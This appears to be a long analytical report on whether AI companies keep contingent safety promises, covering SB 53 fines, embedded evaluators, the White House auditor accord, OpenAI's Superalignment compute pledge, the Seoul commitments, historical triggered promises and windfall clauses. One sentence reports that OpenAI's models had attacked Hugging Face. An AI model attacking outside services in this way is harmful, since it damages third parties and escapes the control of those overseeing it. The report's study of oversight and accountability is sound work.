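Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

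If OpenAI's reading prevails, a company can loosen a promise by interpreting it, without amending it or using an exit clause. SB 53 protects such readings only partially, because its good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its compliance but not a failure to comply. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that it follow the plan and describe it honestly.

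### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes. It takes in $3 million, New York's maximum for repeat violations, in about 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue for any company, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

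The EU bases the maximum fine on a percentage of the previous financial year's turnover, so a fast-growing company faces a smaller fine relative to its current revenue. If the previous year's turnover was a quarter of the current level, the maximum falls to less than three days of current revenue, or about $510 million.

A company that delays a new model still earns revenue from its old ones. It loses only the extra profit the new model would have brought in, plus any customers who leave and don't return. If the new model would add 10% to revenue of $17 billion a quarter, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in sales, minus whatever the company saved by not running the model.

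In the keep-or-break test, a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the sales lost to the delay, even if the company is certain to pay it. The state would have to prove about 780 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, to match those lost sales. A $2 billion EU fine would outweigh them if the company saw more than a 38% chance of paying it, but a $510 million fine would not, even if it were certain. The Commission's power to restrict a model could matter more than either EU fine, because a company shut out of the European market loses sales for as long as the restriction lasts.

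Small fines may still have some effect. A lawsuit can reveal internal documents, and a company could lose customers, staff or political support after an official finding that it broke its word. Those losses belong under reputation in the test, and they depend on someone finding the breach.

### What outside observers may see, publish and stop

Outside evaluators can make that more likely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not authority, because bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct.

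OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The White House accord of September 29, 2026 promised auditors at six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

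| Observer | May see | May publish | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What employee-like access allows | Its own reports; Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions | No announced power |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No announced power |
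| Auditors under the accord | Whatever they need to judge whether the controls work, though the companies have announced no common terms of access | No announced right; they report to a board committee | No announced power |

Even a narrow right to redact can matter a great deal, as it did in METR's November assessment. A right to request delays matters most near a release, when a warning that arrives a month late can no longer affect the decision. METR still has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

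METR's staff could reveal that Anthropic had ignored its own threshold, and the board, a regulator or the public could then react, but METR's staff could not hold back the model themselves. Companies could let evaluators delay a release for a limited period, for example by agreeing to wait 30 days after an evaluator objects in writing. This would restrict companies far less than an open-ended veto and would give the other enforcers time to act.

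The accord's auditors look weaker so far. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the accord, which creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place.

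Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which makes this part of the accord firmer than most voluntary promises. They will find the audit itself harder to judge, because each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. The promised board review is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet by January 31 to review compliance. A company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would therefore have kept its promise.

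## Using indirect evidence before the trigger arrives

Before the trigger arrives, an outsider can look at how the company has handled smaller commitments that are already due, and at what happened to similar promises in other fields when their triggers arrived. Both are weaker evidence than seeing whether the company keeps the promise itself.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The pledge had no trigger, so it took effect at once, and it concerned computing power, which a company can measure.

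Less than a year later, the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The other sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

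OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. According to one of Kahn's sources, it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, for a four-year total of 15 times the first year's amount (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). Giving the problem 20% of the first year's amount every year would take 5.3% of that total, and giving it 5% would take 1.3%. If OpenAI may leave most of the computing power until the fourth year, nobody can prove a breach before July 2027.

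Few people understood the pledge this way. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, as if the pledge covered all the computing resources the company would ever own. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise. He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the pledge for safety work across the company, not for a single team.

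In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute, which partly supports Kwon. But it promised the computing power to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety work in general. OpenAI may still be able to meet the literal terms. But if Kahn's sources are right, its leaders refused chips to the team they had created for this purpose within months of announcing it. That counts against relying on a promise that would require the same leaders to give up more.

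### Scores on the White House commitments

One pledge could be an exception, so it helps to look at more of them. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and labelling AI-generated images. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

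They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 scores each, using only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole group discussed the rest.

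The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did well on duties that cost them little or helped their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces. By the test of real constraint, that promise probably changed nothing. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and a score of zero for 11 of them. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

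A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Some of the 11 also hardly develop models of their own. High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, but it was 84% among the eight companies that made audio or image models. The other eight made neither, so they met much of the commitment without doing anything.

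OpenAI's first place is a reason to use such scores cautiously. It earned the point for advancing safety research even though, by Kahn's account, its leaders were refusing chips to the Superalignment team at the time. Both findings can be true, since the indicator required only public evidence of some constructive steps. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about a commitment, for instance six months after making it, and whether they would have done the same without it. Observers could then tell which promises changed a company's behavior and which described what it already did.

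### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are a closer comparison, because they combine an easier duty that had a deadline with a harder one that applies only when a trigger is met. The easier duty was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The harder one, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the company's thresholds.

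The deadline was February 10, 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 companies had not fully met the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. These results reflect the quality of the documents as well as whether they existed. Meta, for instance, had published a framework a week before the deadline but was still among the ten.

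Four more companies joined after the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025. The deadline probably hurried some companies, since more than half of these policies were announced in 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

Eight signatories had still not published a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken their commitment. The later signatories have a slightly better excuse, because the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety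 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page did not list them until three days before the deadline. That excuse has weakened with time, and it never applied to Mistral or Zhipu, which signed in Seoul. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging both to publish a full framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published a framework by the deadline, and all four have since weakened or dropped promises to pause. Publishing on time therefore did not show that a company's pause promises would last. The Seoul text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, so these changes may not count as breaches. Stelling and colleagues also found many frameworks too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

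### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A company needs people to carry out a promise, so its staffing can reveal more than its paperwork, but outsiders may struggle to establish even basic facts about it. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the change as part of a restructuring.

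OpenAI rejects this account. Constantin (2026) first relayed the Financial Times report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, then added a company spokesperson's response: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI says the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article, and Constantin acknowledged publishing the original without first asking OpenAI for comment.

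The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both say that senior staff are responsible for separate areas of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those staff still count as a team. Constantin argued that no single team has the whole picture any more, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it.

The label matters less than how many people do this work and whether any of them can hold up a release. Neither account includes this information, so the episode is weak evidence in either direction. Departures are somewhat easier to interpret, because people who resign usually give up pay and influence. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. But staff can leave for many reasons, and a company that never hired safety staff would have none to lose.

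### Signs that are hard to fake

A sign of sincerity is hard to fake if it requires spending that a company planning to break its promise would consider wasteful. Four kinds of preparation can meet this standard.

| Sign | Why an insincere company would avoid it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | It can't recover the money if the trigger never arrives | It may relabel ordinary product work as safety |
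| Staff hired | Specialists are scarce, and may object publicly if managers ignore them | They may have no authority over releases |
| Drills run | A drill may show that nobody could carry out the promise | The company may script an easy drill or hide the results |
| Launches delayed | It loses sales and ground to rivals | It may describe an ordinary technical delay as caution |

Spending is the best evidence when it makes sense only if the company means to keep its word. Protecting model weights also protects trade secrets, so a company with no interest in safety would pay for some of it. Filters that block certain requests from paying customers have less commercial benefit, so the filters in Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025 are a better sign. Giving up business is also evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow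 unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute also reports that Amodei later did not know how the military had used the company's system in one strike. A company can therefore give up revenue to keep a limit without being able to check how customers use its system.

A delayed launch is strong evidence if the company says in advance what it is waiting for and doesn't go ahead until it has it. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, so there are now real cases to examine.

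Drills are a relatively inexpensive way to test a commitment before its trigger arrives. An outside observer could give the company, without warning, a mock test result that shows a model over its threshold, then time how long staff take to reach the person who can stop a training run and publish the response time. This would test competence as well as sincerity, since a company that fully intends to pause may discover that nobody on duty has the authority to order a pause.

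Preparation also makes a promise easier to keep. In the earlier example, a six-month pause cost the company $20 billion, and its reasons to pause were worth only $14.1 billion. Suppose it had started building the missing safeguards early and could reach the same level of safety with a three-month pause costing $10 billion. It would then keep its promise, even if its leaders cared no more about safety.

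A good record on cheap duties doesn't show that a company will keep a far more expensive one. A company keeps a duty when breaking it would cost more, so each kept duty shows only that the company will sacrifice at least that much. A company that has kept 20 duties costing $10 million each has shown that it will give up $10 million at a time to keep its word, but not that it will give up $20 billion to keep a single promise.

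An observer learns more from broken duties than from kept ones. In the first section's example, passing an easy test barely raises the chance that a company is sincere, but failing it lowers that chance from 50% to 33%, because companies with symbolic commitments fail twice as often as sincere ones. Some failures have an innocent explanation, since a company may neglect a small duty it considers pointless and still take a large one seriously. Still, an observer should give the most weight to the most demanding duty a company has kept and the easiest one it has broken, rather than to the percentage it has kept.

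### Three promises whose triggers arrived

AI companies have rarely had to keep expensive promises, but governments and investors have made conditional promises for decades. Three of those promises reached their triggers in very different ways.

| | World Bank pandemic bonds | Credit Suisse's contingent bonds | EU deficit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Set numbers of deaths in several countries, continued growth in cases, and at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | The bank's capital falls below 7% of its risk-weighted assets, or it needs rescuing | An annual deficit above 3% of GDP |
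| Judge | AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm | FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator | EU finance ministers, on the Commission's recommendation |
| Delay | 108 days from the first report of the outbreak | None; FINMA acted on the day of the rescue | Ministers suspended action 10 months after opening Germany's case |
| Result | $195.84 million for 64 poor countries | Bondholders lost about 16 billion Swiss francs | No fines |

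Aid had reached West Africa too slowly during the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, so the World Bank set up a facility to pay poor countries in a future outbreak. In 2017, it sold investors $320 million in pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. The riskier bonds paid 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. In return, investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the bonds' conditions.

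COVID-19 met the bonds' payout conditions on April 17, 2020, 37 days after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. By then it had killed about 150,000 people in confirmed cases. The facility then paid the maximum for a coronavirus, which averaged about $3 million per country. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, because it did not kill at least 20 people in a second country. The World Bank later dropped its plans for a second round of bonds.

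After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators encouraged banks to sell bonds that would absorb losses in an emergency. Credit Suisse's contracts allowed its bonds to be written down if the bank's capital ratio fell below 7%, or if the bank needed extraordinary public support to survive. The ratio was a poor warning, because it was still 14.1% at the end of 2022, twice the trigger level, although clients had withdrawn about 110 billion francs in the previous three months.

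On March 19, 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy the bank, and FINMA used the second condition and an emergency decree to order the bonds written down to zero. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received about 3 billion francs. Investors sued, and in October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled the write-down unlawful, partly because it found that the bank had enough capital and that the contracts' conditions had not been met. FINMA said it would appeal. The promise therefore took effect within a day, but more than two years later the parties were still disputing whether its conditions had been met.

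Under the EU's deficit rules, countries that share the euro had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP or face escalating penalties, ending in fines of up to 0.5% of GDP a year. For Germany, the maximum fine would have been roughly €11 billion. Germany had pushed hardest for the rules in the 1990s, but by 2003 Germany and France had deficits of about 4%.

The finance ministers opened a case against Germany in January and one against France in June. In November, the European Commission asked the ministers to take the next step towards penalties. Too few voted for it, and the ministers put both cases on hold instead. Neither country could vote on its own case at that stage, but each could vote on the other's. In July 2004, the European Court of Justice annulled the decision to put the cases on hold, but it did not make the ministers adopt the Commission's proposals. Governments loosened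 the rules in 2005.

### Why the bonds bound and the deficit rules did not

A clear trigger was not enough to make a commitment take effect. The EU's trigger was the simplest of the three, and nobody seriously disputed that France and Germany had exceeded it, but they still controlled their own budgets, and other governments had to choose to punish them. The bonds took effect because investors had already handed over their money and had nothing left to decide once AIR Worldwide or FINMA had made its decision.

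The judges also had different interests. AIR Worldwide had no money at stake. FINMA wanted the rescue to succeed but did not bear the bondholders' losses. The finance ministers had to confront two of the EU's most powerful governments, and some could expect to need the same leniency later.

Both sets of bonds also show how the wording of a trigger can cause problems. The pandemic bonds' fixed numbers left little room for argument, but they made the payout slow and excluded the Ebola outbreak. Credit Suisse's capital ratio didn't set off the trigger during a bank run, and the broader condition used instead led to years of litigation. A capability threshold that relies on one benchmark could similarly miss a dangerous model, while a broad threshold gives a company room to argue that it hasn't been met.

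Most AI companies are closer to France and Germany than to the bondholders, because they keep control of what they have promised to give up. A company that judges its own threshold is even freer in one respect, since it doesn't need other companies to vote for leniency. But companies can copy part of the bonds' design. Suppose the company whose reasons to pause fell $5.9 billion short of the cost had placed $6 billion with a trustee, to be forfeited if an independent panel found that it had failed to pause. Pausing would then have been cheaper than breaking its promise, provided the panel was certain to catch a breach. If the company saw only a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be about $12 billion.

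The comparison has limits. The three cases were chosen because they reached their triggers, so they can't show how often such promises hold. Investors also received interest for taking a risk they could roughly estimate from past outbreaks and bank failures, but nobody has comparable records for dangerous AI capabilities. A trustee can hand over money but can't stop a training run, so a deposit gives a company a reason to pause but doesn't guarantee that it will.

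Delay also harms a pause more than a payment. Money that reached poor countries in the spring of 2020 could still buy tests and protective equipment. But if an AI company releases a better model every three months, a pause that starts 108 days after a model crosses a threshold will begin when the next model is already in use.

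## Promises about money: windfall clauses and OpenAI's return cap

Profits are easier to measure than dangerous capabilities, and a company can hand over money without falling behind its rivals in technology. Promises to share the gains from AI should therefore be among the easiest contingent commitments to write clearly and enforce. The two best-known examples are the windfall clause, which researchers worked out in detail but no company has publicly signed, and OpenAI's return cap, which OpenAI removed after six years.

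### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's annual profit, before income tax, as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. They chose a share because a sum that looks enormous today might look modest in an economy that AI had made several times larger. The company pays a rising percentage on each slice of profit, much as people pay income tax. Their 2020 report offers this schedule as an illustration:

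| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion, which is close to its present level, and a company makes $3 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total is $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit. Other profits give these results:

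| Annual profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $3 trillion | $370.8 billion | 12.4% |
| $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

The payment rises smoothly, so a company always keeps more by earning more.

In 2018, by the report's estimate, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to owe anything, and Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output. In its 2025 financial year, Apple made about $133 billion before tax, which is $13 billion above the threshold, so it would owe 1% of that excess, or $130 million. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also exceeds the threshold. Companies that mainly sell AI are still well below it. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs.

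O'Keefe and colleagues intended the 1% bracket as a rehearsal. Small payments would get the company used to complying and give the recipients a reason to organise themselves while little was at stake. They would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound. Apple or Alphabet could start now, but that would be weak evidence of their sincerity, because a typical Fortune 500 company already gives roughly 1% to charity. The 20% bracket starts at $1.2 trillion in profit, about nine times Apple's.

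### Legal form and reasons to sign

The clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The distributor would accept duties in return, such as setting up charitable programmes, because courts enforce an exchange more readily than a gift. In the United States, a promise to a charity can be binding even if the charity gives nothing in return, though California and New York require that the charity or someone else has acted on the promise.

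Directors must also be legally free to make such a promise. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests and courts expect corporate gifts to be "reasonable". Delaware courts have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. The $3 trillion company would exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for the Facebook of 2005, but nobody could have counted on such a gain when the company granted them.

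In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that shareholders had challenged corporate giving in seven US cases and that the courts had upheld it every time. These precedents are encouraging but not closely comparable, because none of the gifts approached hundreds of billions of dollars.

A company might sign a windfall clause to win goodwill, attract staff and make governments less inclined to tax or seize its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

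The argument for signing weakens as a windfall gets closer. The report's $649 million estimate of today's cost assumes a 1% chance of a windfall and a wait of 41 years. With a 10% chance and a wait of 11 years, the same formula gives about $153 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call the project time-sensitive. The companies that sign most readily may also be the least likely to pay, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

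### A race between companies under the clause

The clause might also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most of society irreversibly.

Each company in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability *s*. A disaster gives every company 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much companies mind losing. At *e* = 0 companies don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

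If the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. It would be more careful if it had a bigger lead or cared less about losing.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a share of the prize, *t*. Let *v* be the value that companies place on a donated dollar compared with one they keep. (Bova and colleagues use 1 − *v*, which they call donation enmity.) The clause then has the same effect on safety as reducing *e* to

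*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* + *tv*)

Suppose companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents and pledge 71% of the prize. In the example, *e* falls from 0.5 to an effective 0.2. The leader's advantage of 0.2 is now enough for full safety, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, even though it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer risks losing everything.

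Companies can also gain by signing before they know who is ahead. Take two companies with *e* = 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each company's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, the chance of disaster is zero and each company's payoff is *v*, the value it places on a donated dollar. They should sign if that value is 58 cents or more. Companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45%, and they should sign if they value a donated dollar at 33 cents or more.

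These results are encouraging, but they depend on how much companies value the donations. If *v* is zero, the formula leaves *e* unchanged, so the clause doesn't improve safety. A founder with strong views about humanity's future might value a donated dollar at 58 cents, but most pension funds would not.

The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A leader far enough ahead to choose full safety even without the clause would lose by signing it.

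Bova and colleagues call the clause "highly credible" because companies rarely want to abandon it once they learn who is ahead. This reasoning covers only companies that change their minds during the race. After a safe win, the danger has passed and the winner would gain by refusing to pay, which is the usual problem of time inconsistency. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not trust each other to pay, but they assume in their calculations that the winner pays.

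### Ways out of the clause

O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simpler ways of evading the clause. Moving profits to a subsidiary wouldn't help a company avoid paying, because the clause would count the profits of the whole corporate group. A company that quickly paid the money to shareholders as dividends would break the law, which allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts.

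Selling the technology to a company outside the clause is harder to prevent. According to the report, the sale price would count as profit, so selling at full value would not avoid the clause. That works for a late sale, when the system's value is known, but an early sale can reduce the payment because the clause applies higher rates to higher profits. Suppose a half-finished system has a 5% chance of earning $10 trillion in one year and will otherwise earn nothing. If the company keeps it, the expected payment is about $89 billion, which is 5% of the $1.77 trillion it would owe after a success. If it sells the system for its expected value of $500 billion, it owes only 1% of $380 billion, or $3.8 billion. The buyer and seller can share the expected saving of about $85 billion.

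A company could also hold its profits down by spending heavily on things it doesn't need. The report suggests basing payments on the company's market value instead, since managers can't easily depress that without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, thought loopholes were the main problem. In a 2020 critique posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company that makes $11 trillion a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. If the people drafting the clause had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. He compared this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two activists who represented themselves. The activists spent about £30,000 and McDonald's reportedly spent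 several million dollars, less than a thousand times as much.

Leike admitted that his numbers were made up, and they are too high for the report's schedule. At a world output of $120 trillion, a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. A commenter objected that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping. Still, a ratio of 200,000 to one is far larger than any in Leike's examples.

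*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, examines what an English court could do about a breach. Courts normally award damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract, but they ignore losses that are "remote speculation". If a company sold its technology years before any windfall, the body meant to distribute the money would have to convince a judge that the company had been on course to earn more than 1% of the world's output.

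The court could instead order the company to do what it promised, but it usually won't if money would be adequate compensation. It also won't if the promise was purely a gift, or if the order would make the company break its contract with an innocent buyer.

The post suggests several repairs:

- A panel of experts, which the two sides would choose in advance, could estimate the distributor's loss. The company would probably press for members who were sceptical about AI.
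- The contract could state that a windfall is not remote speculation. The author thinks a court would more likely than not refuse to enforce this, because it might treat the resulting damages as an unfair penalty.
- The company could promise a special class of shares instead of cash. Courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the recipient can't buy elsewhere.

The problem of speculation mostly affects breaches that happen before the windfall. Once a company's accounts show $3 trillion in profit, a court can work out the debt with simple arithmetic. The company may still gain by refusing to pay. If it sees a 70% chance that a court will eventually make it pay the $370.8 billion, refusal costs it about $260 billion on average, which is less than paying unless its legal fees and lost reputation cost more than $111 billion.

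A company this rich might also be able to intimidate or bribe the people enforcing the law. The 2020 report suggests choosing a jurisdiction with strong courts, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help against a company that still obeys judges. O'Keefe said in his talk that he didn't expect the project to solve the wider problem.

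### Who would spend the money

The report calls for a distributor that spends money effectively, is accountable for its decisions, has some claim to represent the people it serves, and is acceptable to the companies that sign. These aims conflict. Giving a company influence over the spending would make it more willing to sign, but part of the clause's purpose is to stop a few shareholders from gaining too much power.

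An equal payment to everyone would avoid many arguments over who deserves help, but $370.8 billion shared among 8.2 billion people is only about $45 each. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a mixture that could include cash. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash grants.

The choice of recipient also affects whether anyone would enforce the clause. One distributor expecting $370.8 billion would have a strong reason to sue, whereas billions of people expecting $45 each would struggle to organise a case. That alone makes the report's proposal for a small number of distributors sensible, although it leaves open who would appoint the people running them.

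Taxation would more easily settle who has the authority to spend the windfall, since elected governments already decide how to spend public money. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxing windfalls but doubt that governments would share the proceeds with the rest of the world. Their proposal would allow a well-designed global tax to replace payments under the clause.

### No signatories, and a different proposal

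O'Keefe said in 2019 that his team had informally pitched the windfall clause to a few places and that reactions were generally positive. OpenAI helped fund the research. But the Future of Life Institute still calls the clause a "proposed mechanism". The institute also describes a planned Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share, though the fund could not oblige companies to pay into it.

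Some current proposals would take a share of AI companies immediately. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a proposed US law, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, and pay out 5% of its value each year. The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay every American about $1,000 a year. It quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of public wealth funds, though neither quotation supports a 50% tax.

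Such a law would remove most of the problems in this report's earlier steps, because companies would give up the shares within 90 days and could not reconsider once the shares became valuable. But it would be far harder to pass. The 2020 report warned that a government that took company shares would face fierce political opposition and might have to compensate the owners. The money would also go to Americans, while the windfall clause was meant to benefit everyone.

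### How OpenAI's cap changed and disappeared

OpenAI came closer to a windfall clause than any other leading AI company. In 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit. It expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

In 2023, The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. With compounding, a limit of 100 times the investment becomes about 249 times after five years and 619 times after ten. An investment that was below the cap in 2025 and grew by less than 20% a year afterwards would never reach it, although investors whose money takes longer to pay off can reasonably expect a higher limit.

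In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would replace the cap with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI completed the change on October 28. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the business and hold shares worth about $130 billion. That stake was about 26% of the company. The Foundation would also receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

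The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have blocked the restructuring. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but abandoned that part of the plan after talks with both offices and opposition from Musk, former employees and others. Taylor writes that the discussions lasted nearly a year and led to "several changes". The attorneys general therefore had influence, but they allowed OpenAI to remove the cap.

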